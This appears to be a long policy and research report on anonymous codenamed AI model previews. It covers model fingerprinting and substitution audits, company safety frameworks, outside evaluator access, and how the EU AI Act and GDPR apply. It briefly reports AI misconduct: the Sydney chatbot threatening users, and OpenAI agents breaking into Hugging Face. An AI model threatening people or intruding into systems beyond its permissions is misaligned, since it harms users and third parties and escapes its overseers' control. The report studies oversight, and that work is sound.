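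Casual users could not tell where the model came from, but specialists could from how it divided text into tokens and formatted its requests to use other software. They posted their guesses on Twitter. OpenRouter's staff had expected and accepted that determined people would work out the name, but wanted to avoid leaking it themselves during the trial of about two weeks.

Token counts remain useful clues because they are harder to change than error messages. A gateway can rewrite an error message as it passes through, but a model's tokenizer is fixed before training starts, and the model cannot work with a different one. Rewriting the counts would confuse programmers who use them to stay within the context window. Withholding them is simpler, particularly for a free model, where they aren't needed for billing. Xi could not run the token test on Big Pickle, OpenCode's long-running anonymous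 model, because OpenCode's service did not provide usable counts.

### Statistical audits

Researchers now use statistics to identify models that already have a name. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026), Miao, Huang and colleagues ask a model many times to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. A model asked for a random number picks some numbers more often than others, and these preferences differ between models, so the pattern of choices can be used to identify the model.

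An audit uses five such questions and 250 requests, and compares the answers with a stored set from the official service. For each question, a test produces a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if both services behaved identically. The method then combines the five p-values with a formula in which the smallest has the most influence. Suppose one question gives 0.0005 and the other four give 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. If the questions are weighted equally, the combined value is about 0.0025, well below the 0.05 threshold for raising an alarm. A plain average would be 0.44, and the audit would miss the difference found by the first question.

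The team tested 16 models by passing each off as each of the other 15, for a total of 240 pairings, and reports high detection rates. It estimated the cost of an audit for four models at between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

Auditors can also estimate how much traffic a reseller diverts. Suppose the advertised model picks the number 7 in 60% of its answers and the suspected substitute does so in 20%. If the reseller's service picks it 48% of the time, it has moved 12 points across the 40-point gap between the two models, so about 30% of requests are going to the substitute. In simulations, the estimates became more accurate as the number of requests grew. The method assumes that the reseller diverts requests at random. A reseller that recognised the audit's questions could send those to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute.

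A test like this compares the service with a trustworthy copy of the advertised model. No such copy is available for an anonymous preview of an unreleased model, so Xi had to rely on traits shared across a model family, such as the tokenizer.

### Honest changes that look like substitution

A test that detects any difference in behaviour will also flag harmless ones. Miao and colleagues found that for some models even minor configuration changes triggered an alarm, and they acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a substituted model from other changes to the service.

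In a November paper, Lu and colleagues measured how serious this problem is for coding agents, where the provider controls most of the settings. They ran one model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine legitimate configurations, switching its step-by-step reasoning on or off, changing the system prompt, or using a slightly less precise version of the weights. They then tested six published audit methods, each set to flag an honest service at most 5% of the time. Every method exceeded that rate in at least one configuration, and three flagged the service every time it ran with reasoning off.

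When Lu and colleagues ran their own tests against a single reference configuration, the average rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four. A larger sample makes a statistical test more sensitive to every real difference, including one caused by a new system prompt.

Loosening the test doesn't help either. Three legitimate configurations differed more from the default than three altered versions of the model did, so a tolerance wide enough to accept the legitimate ones also accepted all three altered versions.

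CertClaim tests a provider's claim about which model it runs, starting with a list of every configuration the provider may use. The auditor runs the genuine model in each one and rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. Across eight advertised models, CertClaim kept false accusations within the allowed limit in every setting. Its average score for separating honest services from substitutes was above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while every earlier method stayed below 0.77.

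The list has to define what counts as the same model. Lu and colleagues treat 8-bit versions of Qwen's weights as legitimate and Qwen's official 4-bit version as a substitute, although the company publishes that one too. A customer might draw the line elsewhere, and few contracts are likely to specify one. Several of the team also work at StepFun, which sells models and has an interest in audits that don't accuse honest providers. Their finding nonetheless affects the results on resellers, because LLMmap, the tool behind the 45.83% figure, was one of the six methods. Altered settings could explain some of the 11 failures. They less easily explain a drop from 84% to 37% on medical questions, though a faulty service could cause one.

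A provider that wants customers to believe its claims about which model it runs could help the auditor. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking the short summaries of reasoning that many services now show beside their answers. The auditor gives each model its own secret set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in its summaries. To check a service, the auditor counts how often those words appear. Only the summary is marked, so a provider could still use a different model for the answer. Heavily rewriting a summary also weakens the signal. A developer that runs anonymous previews could in principle accept such marks so that a regulator, but not the public, could check which model was running.

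### Preview settings and final settings

Identifying a preview doesn't establish that it was the product the company later sold. Xi's records allow a comparison of one setting, the context window.

| Codename | Preview's limit in tokens | Released model | Released model's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha | 1,048,576 | GPT-4.1 | 1,047,576 |
| Polaris Alpha | 262,144 | GPT-5.1 | 400,000 |
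| Ox Alpha | 1,048,576 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 1,310,720 |
| Sonoma Dusk Alpha | 2,000,000 | Grok 4 Fast | 2 million |
| Hunter Alpha | 1,048,576 | MiMo-V2-Pro | 1 million |
| Pony Alpha | 200,000 | GLM-5 | 200,000 |

OpenAI lowered the context limit by exactly 1,000 tokens for GPT-4.1, which hardly anyone would notice. It raised Polaris Alpha's limit by about half for GPT-5.1, and Z.ai raised Ox Alpha's by exactly a quarter. Someone who gave up on Polaris Alpha because a very long document did not fit would have underestimated the finished product.

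A company can change the limit without retraining the model, for example to save memory during a free trial, so these differences are not evidence of new weights. Equal limits are not evidence of the same weights either. Hunter Alpha had the same limit as MiMo-V2-Pro, yet Xiaomi called Hunter Alpha an early version. Ox Alpha's token counts still differed from GLM-5.3-Flash's by the same amount after the reveal, but this would have been true even if Z.ai had trained the model further in the meantime, because more training does not normally change a tokenizer.

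## Safety testing and safety documents before a preview

Fingerprinting may show whose model is behind a codename, but not whether the company tested it for danger before public release. For that, outsiders have to rely on developers' *safety frameworks*, in which companies set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that threatens its users, as Sydney did, could pass every test in it, so the company would need other rules to deal with the problem.

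### What counts as a release

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all make a release depend on some assessment of risk, but only Google defines what a release is. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines an *external deployment* as a release to anyone outside Google. Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model (one that comes close to or exceeds Google's other models), Google assesses how near the model is to its danger thresholds. It may skip this assessment for a "low-risk" deployment if an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. Low-risk deployments are small, private and restricted to particular groups, such as a few trusted testers.

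By these definitions, Google should assess a new frontier model before testing it under a codename on Arena, because Arena is open to the public. Google might reply that it is releasing the model only to Arena, a particular organisation, but by that reasoning almost any release through another company would count as private. The exemption fits a trial among a partner's own staff much better than it fits a test on Arena or a new feature for the partner's customers.

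The other four companies use vaguer terms. OpenAI tests "every frontier model" that it plans to deploy externally, and xAI (2026) calls its evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires tests before "deployment", while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "publicly deployed" models. Each of these terms would naturally include a model that anyone can use for free through OpenRouter, and none of the companies makes an exception for models whose makers are hidden. The policies are less strict about limited access. xAI requires its evaluations before "wider deployment", which leaves room for a narrower release first, and Microsoft counts a phased release to trusted users among its safety measures.

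A codenamed public preview should therefore go through the same review as a named launch. But companies have a lot of discretion over whether a model needs that review. OpenAI's framework applies only if a deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. In doubtful cases its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, decides. Google treats every version from the same main training run as one model, and repeats the full assessment only if a later version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier conclusion. So if the public first uses an unfinished version, that version is due for the full assessment, and the finished one may get only a lighter check.

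Microsoft's framework might not apply to a repeat of the Bing launch. It covers another company's model only if Microsoft trains it further with more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Models below that threshold fall under Microsoft's general AI rules and any joint review with the supplier, such as the Deployment Safety Board. Cursor's Composer 2 would be well over the threshold. Cursor said that Kimi, the original model, accounted for a quarter of the computing, which would mean the later training used three times as much as the original.

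### Tested at deployment, published at launch

The rules on testing and publishing apply at different times. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, requires tests before deployment but a system card or similar report "when a model launches". The *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to publishing results for "major deployments". A codenamed preview isn't a launch in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI could call it minor. The company could therefore test a model fully, let the public use it for two weeks and publish nothing until the announcement without breaking the commitments in either document, although the law may set earlier deadlines for publishing.

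Microsoft promises to publish each model's abilities, limits and risk rating, but does not say when. Google's section on disclosure is mostly about telling governments when a model poses a serious risk that Google has not dealt with.

Under its current policy, Anthropic would find it hard to preview a much more capable model in secret. It publishes a Risk Report on its publicly deployed models every three to six months, plus a separate analysis whenever it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If a codenamed preview counts as public deployment, Anthropic would have to publish an account of the model's risks while hiding that the model was its own. A model below that capability threshold could be previewed and withdrawn between two reports without appearing in either.

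The companies mostly judge their own compliance. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which executives can reject. A committee of the board can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, but OpenAI (2025) described its role as overseeing "major model releases", so a preview might not reach it. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's rules for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The exemption for trusted testers is an example, since Google decides who is trusted and whether the risk is acceptable.

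Safety frameworks can also become outdated as models advance. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest danger level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document in August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the existing version.

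Independent grades give a rough idea of how seriously a company takes safety. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the highest overall grade, OpenAI led on risk assessment, and xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek failed. xAI and Mistral have run codenamed previews on OpenRouter, but the grades cover each company's whole record, not its previews specifically.

### The Seoul commitments

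Microsoft traces its framework to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and 15 other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development, including before deployment. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

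The commitments set no deadline for publishing a model's test results. Signatories agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but could withhold sensitive commercial information if revealing it would do more harm than good. The commitments also do not define deployment. A signatory can therefore test a model, preview it anonymously and publish the results later without breaking the commitments. It would break them if it started the preview before the assessment, but users cannot see which came first.

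Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under the name Zhipu. If Ox Alpha counted as a frontier model, the company had promised to assess it before letting anyone use it. Xiaomi was not among the original 16 signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published frameworks, none of them Chinese, so neither company is included. The list uses an older name for xAI's framework, which xAI renamed in June 2026, so it may also miss newer Chinese documents.

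Z.ai considers at least some dangers before a release. In August 2026 it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It is not known whether GLM-5.3-Flash went through a similar check before Ox Alpha opened to the public.

### Six releases

The table compares the first public use of six models with their safety documents. For GPT-4, first public use means the launch of the new Bing, although some people in India had used the model earlier.

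| Model | First public use | Safety document | Delay | Version covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Bing, 7 February 2023 | System card, 14 March 2023 | 5 weeks | An early version and the launch version |
| GPT-4.1 | Quasar Alpha, April 2025 | No system card | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | Polaris Alpha, November 2025 | Addendum to GPT-5's system card, 12 November 2025 | About a week | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking |
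| Grok 4 Fast | Sonoma Dusk Alpha, September 2025 | Model card, 19 September 2025 | About two weeks | Grok 4 Fast |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | Hunter Alpha, March 2026 | None identified | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Ox Alpha, 20 August 2026 | Technical model card, 26 August 2026; no safety results identified | 6 days | Released weights |

None of these models is known to have had a public safety document when people first used it, but the developers may still have tested them. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, months before Bing's launch, and described their work in the system card.

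The GPT-4 system card covers two versions, an early one with few safeguards and the one OpenAI launched. Neither is known to be the version that ran in Bing.

Even when a model launches under its real name, its developer may not publish a safety document. OpenAI told TechCrunch in April 2025 that GPT-4.1, which people had earlier tried as Quasar Alpha, was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. Yet OpenAI had advertised it as a clear improvement on GPT-4o, particularly at coding.

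The safety documents for GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast came out when the models launched under those names, and some of the results apply to the previews better than others. OpenAI tests dangerous abilities using a model's most powerful settings and a version that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. If the model stays below a danger threshold in those tests, a preview of it with a shorter context window probably does too. Results on refusals and honesty apply less reliably to a preview, since developers often change that behaviour late in training. Polaris Alpha's users could not assume that it refused dangerous requests as reliably as the model described in the system card.

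It is unclear whether Xiaomi published safety results for MiMo-V2-Pro, or whether any such results cover the early test build that ran as Hunter Alpha. GLM-5.3-Flash has a model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) draws on the card for the model's size, training data, architecture and context window, but mentions no safety tests. The article gives the context window as 1,048,576 tokens, the same as Ox Alpha's, whereas Xi recorded a larger limit for the released model. The card may therefore match the preview's settings better than those of the service Z.ai later sold.

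Z.ai also left outsiders little time to react, because it revealed the model's identity and released its weights together, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported. After learning whom to contact, a safety researcher had a few hours to raise a concern before it was too late to stop the release.

### Access for outside testers

Some developers let governments and independent organisations test a model before release. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would ask both to evaluate Astra's hacking abilities before deployment, and would give them guidance and security measures to do this safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Henry de Zoete, director of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, told a parliamentary committee chair that the institute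 had tested Astra before its public release.

The institute lost some of this access in September. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release tests of one of its models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, De Zoete wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them.

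The companies did not respond to ITPro's request for confirmation, and Politico's account relies on unnamed sources. A senior American official defended the request, telling Politico it was the policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Astra, unless American agencies had already finished testing it or the policy was newer than the official implied.

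An anonymous preview would undermine a policy of testing models in their home country first. A model on OpenRouter becomes available in many countries at once, so British officials could have used a codenamed American model before American testers had finished with it. But a preview is a poor substitute for early access, because the officials would have been ordinary users, without the developer's help and under a licence that forbids bypassing the model's safety features.

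The developers' frameworks don't guarantee outside tests before a preview. OpenAI brings in independent evaluators if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing and suitable ones are available. At Microsoft, internal experts who do not work on the model make that decision. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information a safety researcher would consider important. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review. Reviewers have about 30 days to comment, so their findings could arrive long after a week-long preview ended.

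Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' reports, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports but did remove confidential information. In an anonymous preview, the developer's name is confidential, so an evaluator might have to wait until the developer is revealed before reporting a danger under the model's real name.

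Even investigators with close access need time to produce reliable findings. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. They needed six days over three visits, the same length as Ox Alpha's preview. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

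### Previews as tests

Developers can reply that a limited preview is a safety test, because the public finds faults that a laboratory misses. Kevin Scott made this argument about Bing, and OpenAI's frameworks partly support it. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do in real use. Some abilities appear only after people find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to new tools.

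The size of a preview helps most with rare faults. If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, and conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, a team that holds 1,000 test conversations has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it. In a preview with 100,000 conversations, users will almost certainly run into it, probably about ten times.

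But the developer also has to find out about the fault. If only one in a hundred of those people reports it, the chance that the developer receives even one report falls back to about 9.5%. A report can also fail to reach the right people, as Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney did. A provider that keeps prompts and answers, as Ox Alpha's did, can search them for faults without waiting for complaints. This works for crashes, failed tool calls and insults, which are easy to recognise, but less well for a security hole in generated code that neither the user nor the developer notices.

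Previews are worst at finding the catastrophic risks that the frameworks were written for. Testing whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon requires specialists, a version of the model that does not refuse, and a safe place to work. Programmers trying a free coding model won't run that test. Someone who asks with bad intentions won't report the answer, and if the model helps, the preview has caused the harm it was supposed to prevent. Before running its automated tests, OpenAI sets the scores that would signal danger. Without such limits, a developer can get plenty of feedback from a preview and still not know when to stop.

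An anonymous preview on a gateway is limited mainly in time, whereas Microsoft's phased releases go to defined groups of trusted users and Google's exemption is for small, private groups. News Anyway reported that Ox Alpha processed about 23 trillion tokens during its six-day preview, roughly 2.3 times as many as the next biggest launch on OpenRouter. A trial on that scale can be useful after the developer has tested for severe risks, but it exposes too many people to the model to be a substitute for those tests.

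What users find also applies mainly to the version they used. If a developer fixes a fault before launch, it has to check that the fix worked and did not create another problem. A week of public use of Hunter Alpha, Xiaomi's early test build, could not show whether the changes Xiaomi later made to turn it into MiMo-V2-Pro were safe.

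## European Union law

The companies' safety frameworks leave them considerable room to decide whether a preview counts as a release. The European Union's AI Act settles this with a definition. A developer's duties begin when it first makes a model available on the Union's market, regardless of when or whether it announces the model.

These duties apply to *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission, the Union's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test: a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and it can generate language,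 or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about that much, so the best-known codenamed models almost certainly qualify.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, mainly by postponing the rules for high-risk systems. It did not change the definitions that matter for previews or the list of duties for general-purpose models.

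### When a model reaches the market

*Placing on the market* means making a model available in the Union for the first time. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines making available as any supply for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. The guidelines' examples include access through an API, a cloud service, a download, a mobile app and a chatbot on a website. Users reach codenamed models through an API on OpenRouter and through a website chatbot on Arena.

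A free preview therefore counts if it is commercial. A developer would find it hard to argue that it earns nothing from a preview on OpenRouter and is only doing research, because OpenRouter's licence describes users' content as what they give in return for access. Similarly, when the Commission decides whether an open-source model is free, it treats access that requires people to hand over personal data as a form of payment, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. That interpretation concerns a different rule, so it only suggests how the Commission might treat previews.

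Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the Act still covers providers outside the Union if they place models on its market. Under the guidelines, a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the Union is the model's provider if that company builds it into a product and launches the product in the Union. The model reaches the Union's market on the day the product does. The developer can avoid being the provider only by ruling out use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the partner becomes the provider.

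If these rules had applied in February 2023, GPT-4 would have entered the European market on the day Europeans could first use it in Bing. OpenAI's documents would have been due then, up to five weeks before it announced the model. Microsoft would have been the provider of the *AI system*, the Act's term for a product built on a model. The trial in India would have created no obligations under the Act, which covers only the Union's market.

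Calling a preview an early version does not postpone the date a model reaches the market either. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run begins as part of the same model's life. If Xiaomi made MiMo-V2-Pro by training Hunter Alpha further, the two are one model, which reached the market as Hunter Alpha. This approach can also help a developer. If OpenAI built Polaris Alpha on the main training run behind GPT-5, it placed no new model on the market with the preview and only had to update its existing documents.

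### Testing before release

Developers' best defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development on a model until the model is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception for prototypes. Neither exception applies once the model is on the market, and a public preview probably counts as placing it there. To rely on Article 2(8) after a preview, the developer would have to show that the preview wasn't a commercial supply.

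Tests inside the company are clearly exempt, and work by outside experts hired to attack the model very probably is too. Early access for customers is less clearly exempt. The guidelines treat a model as on the market once its developer makes it available to a "downstream actor" in the Union, meaning a company further along the supply chain. A confidential trial with one European software company that builds the model into its product could therefore count as placing the model on the market.

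The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act allows such tests without treating them as a release, but only on conditions that anonymous previews don't meet. One route is open only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so a general coding model would not normally qualify. That route also requires participants' informed consent, and the developer must give them contact details for itself or its legal representative.

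The other route is a *regulatory sandbox*, a trial supervised by a public authority under a plan it has agreed to. Member states must have at least one sandbox running by August 2027. The 2026 amendments also allow the AI Office to set one up for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. A developer might use a sandbox to test a model under a codename while the regulator knows whose it is, but an authority probably would not agree to a trial open to anyone online.

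The Act defines real-world testing as the testing of an AI system, but a preview on a gateway offers only a model. A developer could therefore argue that the last sentence of Article 2(8) does not apply to the preview. This argument would help the developer little, because the exclusion would still end once the model was on the market.

### Whether a provider needs a name

The Act puts its duties on the *provider*, a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". Read literally, this definition excludes a developer that hides its name. It would also exclude OpenRouter, which neither develops its stealth models nor commissions them. On this reading, nobody would have been responsible under these rules for Ox Alpha during its six days on the European market.

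The Commission would almost certainly reject that reading. The phrase about names is clearly meant to cover companies that sell someone else's work under their own brand. The Austrian regulator RTR explains it this way, treating a company that commissions a model and markets it under its own name as the provider. In the guidelines' examples for developers, a developer is the provider if it uploads its model to another company's catalogue or supplies it to a partner, and neither example depends on a name. A codename may also function as a trademark, because the developer uses it to distinguish its product from others. Under the contrary reading, any company could escape the Act by leaving its name off its model.

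The literal reading still has some merit. European courts require the rules behind a penalty to be clear, so a company facing a fine for an anonymous preview would cite the definition. The guidelines don't discuss unnamed models, the 2026 amendments didn't change the wording, and no court is known to have ruled on the question. The argument is weaker once the developer is marketing the model under its own name.

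When a model's brand is public but its base model is not, the brand name helps to identify the provider. A company that significantly modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version. As a rough guide, a modification is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. By Cursor's figures, the later training of Composer 2 used about nine times that threshold. In the EU, Cursor would have to provide documentation for Composer 2, but only on its own changes and the data it added.

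Lawyers have questioned this test. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that some institutions have quickly changed a model's abilities with little extra data and far less than a third of the computing. A company that did this could sell a markedly different model without anyone having to produce new documentation for it. The first criterion in the guidelines is whether the model's abilities have changed significantly, so the Commission could depart from the one-third threshold, but it has not explained when it would.

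### The duties and their dates

Most of the duties must be met by the day the model reaches the market. The list below draws on the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines and the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of detailed commitments that companies can use to show that they comply.

| Duty | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of design, training and testing | On reaching the market, then kept up to date | The AI Office, on request |
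| Information for companies that build on the model | On reaching the market, then kept up to date | Those companies |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | On reaching the market | The AI Office can ask about it |
| Summary of the training content | On reaching the market | The public |
| Authorised representative in the Union, for providers based elsewhere | Before reaching the market | The AI Office |
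| Notice of a model with systemic risk | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | The Commission |
| Safety and security report under the Code | On reaching the market, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first | The AI Office |

The last two rows apply only to models with *systemic risk*, those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, would pass the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission allows an error of 30% in a provider's estimate. It can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable.

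A provider usually knows how much computing power it will use to train a model, so the notice can be due before training begins. The provider may argue in the notice that the model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Throughout the model's life, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

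In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The guidelines count the computing used to generate private training text this way, but not the computing used to train the larger model. A fast, cheap version of a flagship model could therefore fall below 10^25 FLOP while keeping much of the flagship's ability. Such versions are also good candidates for free previews with heavy traffic.

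Almost everything in the table goes to officials or business customers. A developer could send the Commission its notice and safety report, appoint a representative in Dublin or Paris, and still keep its name from the public. The exception is the summary of training content, which providers must publish by the date the model reaches the Union's market. The Commission's template for the summary begins with the provider's name and contact details, followed by the model's name and that date. A provider that fills in the template truthfully and publishes it alongside a codenamed model therefore cannot stay anonymous.

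Information for companies that build on a model is a less direct problem for anonymous previews. It should cover the model's intended tasks, architecture, size and training data sources. The Act's list doesn't include the provider's name, so a platform could pass the information on without naming the developer. But the form in the Code of Practice starts with the provider's legal name, which a developer that has signed the Code would have to give to anyone building a product on the preview.

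Signing the Code is optional. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Soares names no Chinese company. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity, so the Commission can no longer make the safety report mandatory for everyone that way.

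### Ox Alpha in Europe

Z.ai opened Ox Alpha to the public on 20 August 2026, 18 days after the Commission's powers took effect. The model generated text and code and accepted images and video, so it was a general-purpose model under any interpretation. OpenRouter's stealth licence does not exclude Europeans, but it allows providers to add their own terms. If people in the Union could use the model, it reached the Union's market that day as a free but commercial service.

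Z.ai could not have relied on the exclusion for testing, because the test was open to the public and took place outside any sandbox. The Commission would probably consider Z.ai the provider from the first day, even though its name appeared nowhere.

Z.ai's duties were then heavier during the preview than after it. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to prepare technical documentation, give information to other companies or appoint an authorised representative. The exemption requires public weights and a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. Z.ai published the weights on 26 August, so for the six days before that it needed a representative in the Union and a full set of documents. From the 26th it probably needed neither, if the licence qualified.

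No exemption covers the duty to publish a summary of training content. Z.ai could not have published the summary with Ox Alpha without identifying itself as the developer, so it was probably in breach until at least the reveal. No authority is known to have found a breach, and Z.ai could contest several steps in this reasoning, especially the meaning of "under its own name".

The largest unknown is whether GLM-5.3-Flash carries systemic risk. If its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, Z.ai should have notified the Commission well before August, and publishing the weights would not have exempted it from any obligation. The Commission would then have known that Z.ai was training a powerful model, but not necessarily that Europeans were already using it as Ox Alpha. The notice has to state the amount of computing and how the provider estimated it, but the guidelines do not list a codename among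 the details to include.

The AI Act gave users no right to learn any of this. Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Deepfakes also need labels, and AI-generated content needs marks that software can detect, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). None of these rules requires a company to name the model. A coding assistant running Ox Alpha, Big Pickle or any other codenamed model would have met the first rule by telling users "you are talking to an AI".

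### Personal data

Data protection law gives users stronger safeguards. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a prompt contains information about an identifiable person, even if that is only a programmer's name in source code. It also covers companies outside the Union that offer services to people there, and the amended AI Act does not change it.

A company's obligations depend largely on whether it is a *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, or a *processor*, which only handles it on a controller's behalf. An anonymous developer that trains on prompts for its own benefit is very likely a controller. One that answers prompts and then deletes them looks more like a processor. Ox Alpha's provider fell between the two, since it kept prompts without training on them and users could not find out why it kept them.

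A controller must tell people who it is when it collects data directly from them, or within a reasonable period of no more than a month if the data comes from somewhere else. Z.ai might argue that it received prompts from OpenRouter and so had up to a month. In that case, its reveal on the sixth day could have been early enough, provided it then gave users the other details the law requires, such as why it uses their data and how long it keeps it. If Big Pickle's developer is a controller, it cannot make this argument, because it was still unnamed after 283 days.

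A platform that is a controller must also disclose "the recipients or categories of recipients" of personal data. OpenRouter could argue that "the provider of the model" is a category. In their guidance, European data protection authorities prefer that companies name the recipients, and they expect a company that gives only categories to explain why that is fair and to be as specific as it can.

People have a stronger right to know who received their data if they request access to it. In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that a company must then name the actual recipients, unless it cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. In those cases it may give just the categories of recipient. The company normally has a month to reply. Most previews end before that, but a European whose personal data went to Big Pickle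 could ask OpenCode who received it, and a promise to keep the developer's name secret would be a poor reason to refuse.

Hashing identifiers probably doesn't remove OpenRouter's duty to disclose who receives users' prompts. The Court of Justice held in September 2025 that data without names may not count as personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. It also held that the company collecting the data must judge its duty to disclose recipients from its own position at the time of collection. OpenRouter can link prompts to accounts, so it would owe the disclosure even if the developer could not link them. The prompts may also contain names.

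Sending personal data outside the Union requires a separate legal basis. The simplest is a Commission decision that the other country protects data adequately, which China does not have. The usual alternative is a set of standard contract clauses, together with an assessment of whether the recipient's government could access the data. OpenRouter knows who its stealth providers are and could sign such clauses with them. But a controller must also tell people that it intends to send their data outside the Union and on what basis, and the stealth licence lets OpenRouter withhold a provider's "origin". If "origin" includes the country, this licence term conflicts with the GDPR whenever a prompt from Europe contains personal data that the provider will handle outside the Union.

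The Irish data protection authority punished this kind of omission in May 2025, when it fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of user data to China. Of that, €45 million was for an earlier privacy policy that did not name China among the countries involved. The case concerned staff in China who had remote access to data stored elsewhere, so a Chinese developer could not avoid the rules merely by running a preview on servers in Singapore. TikTok said it would appeal.

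The GDPR allows a transfer if a person explicitly consents after learning of the risks, but consent is a weak substitute because it is hard to see how people can assess the risks of sending data to an unnamed company in an unnamed country. Some of these rules may change, as a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

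### What the AI Office can do
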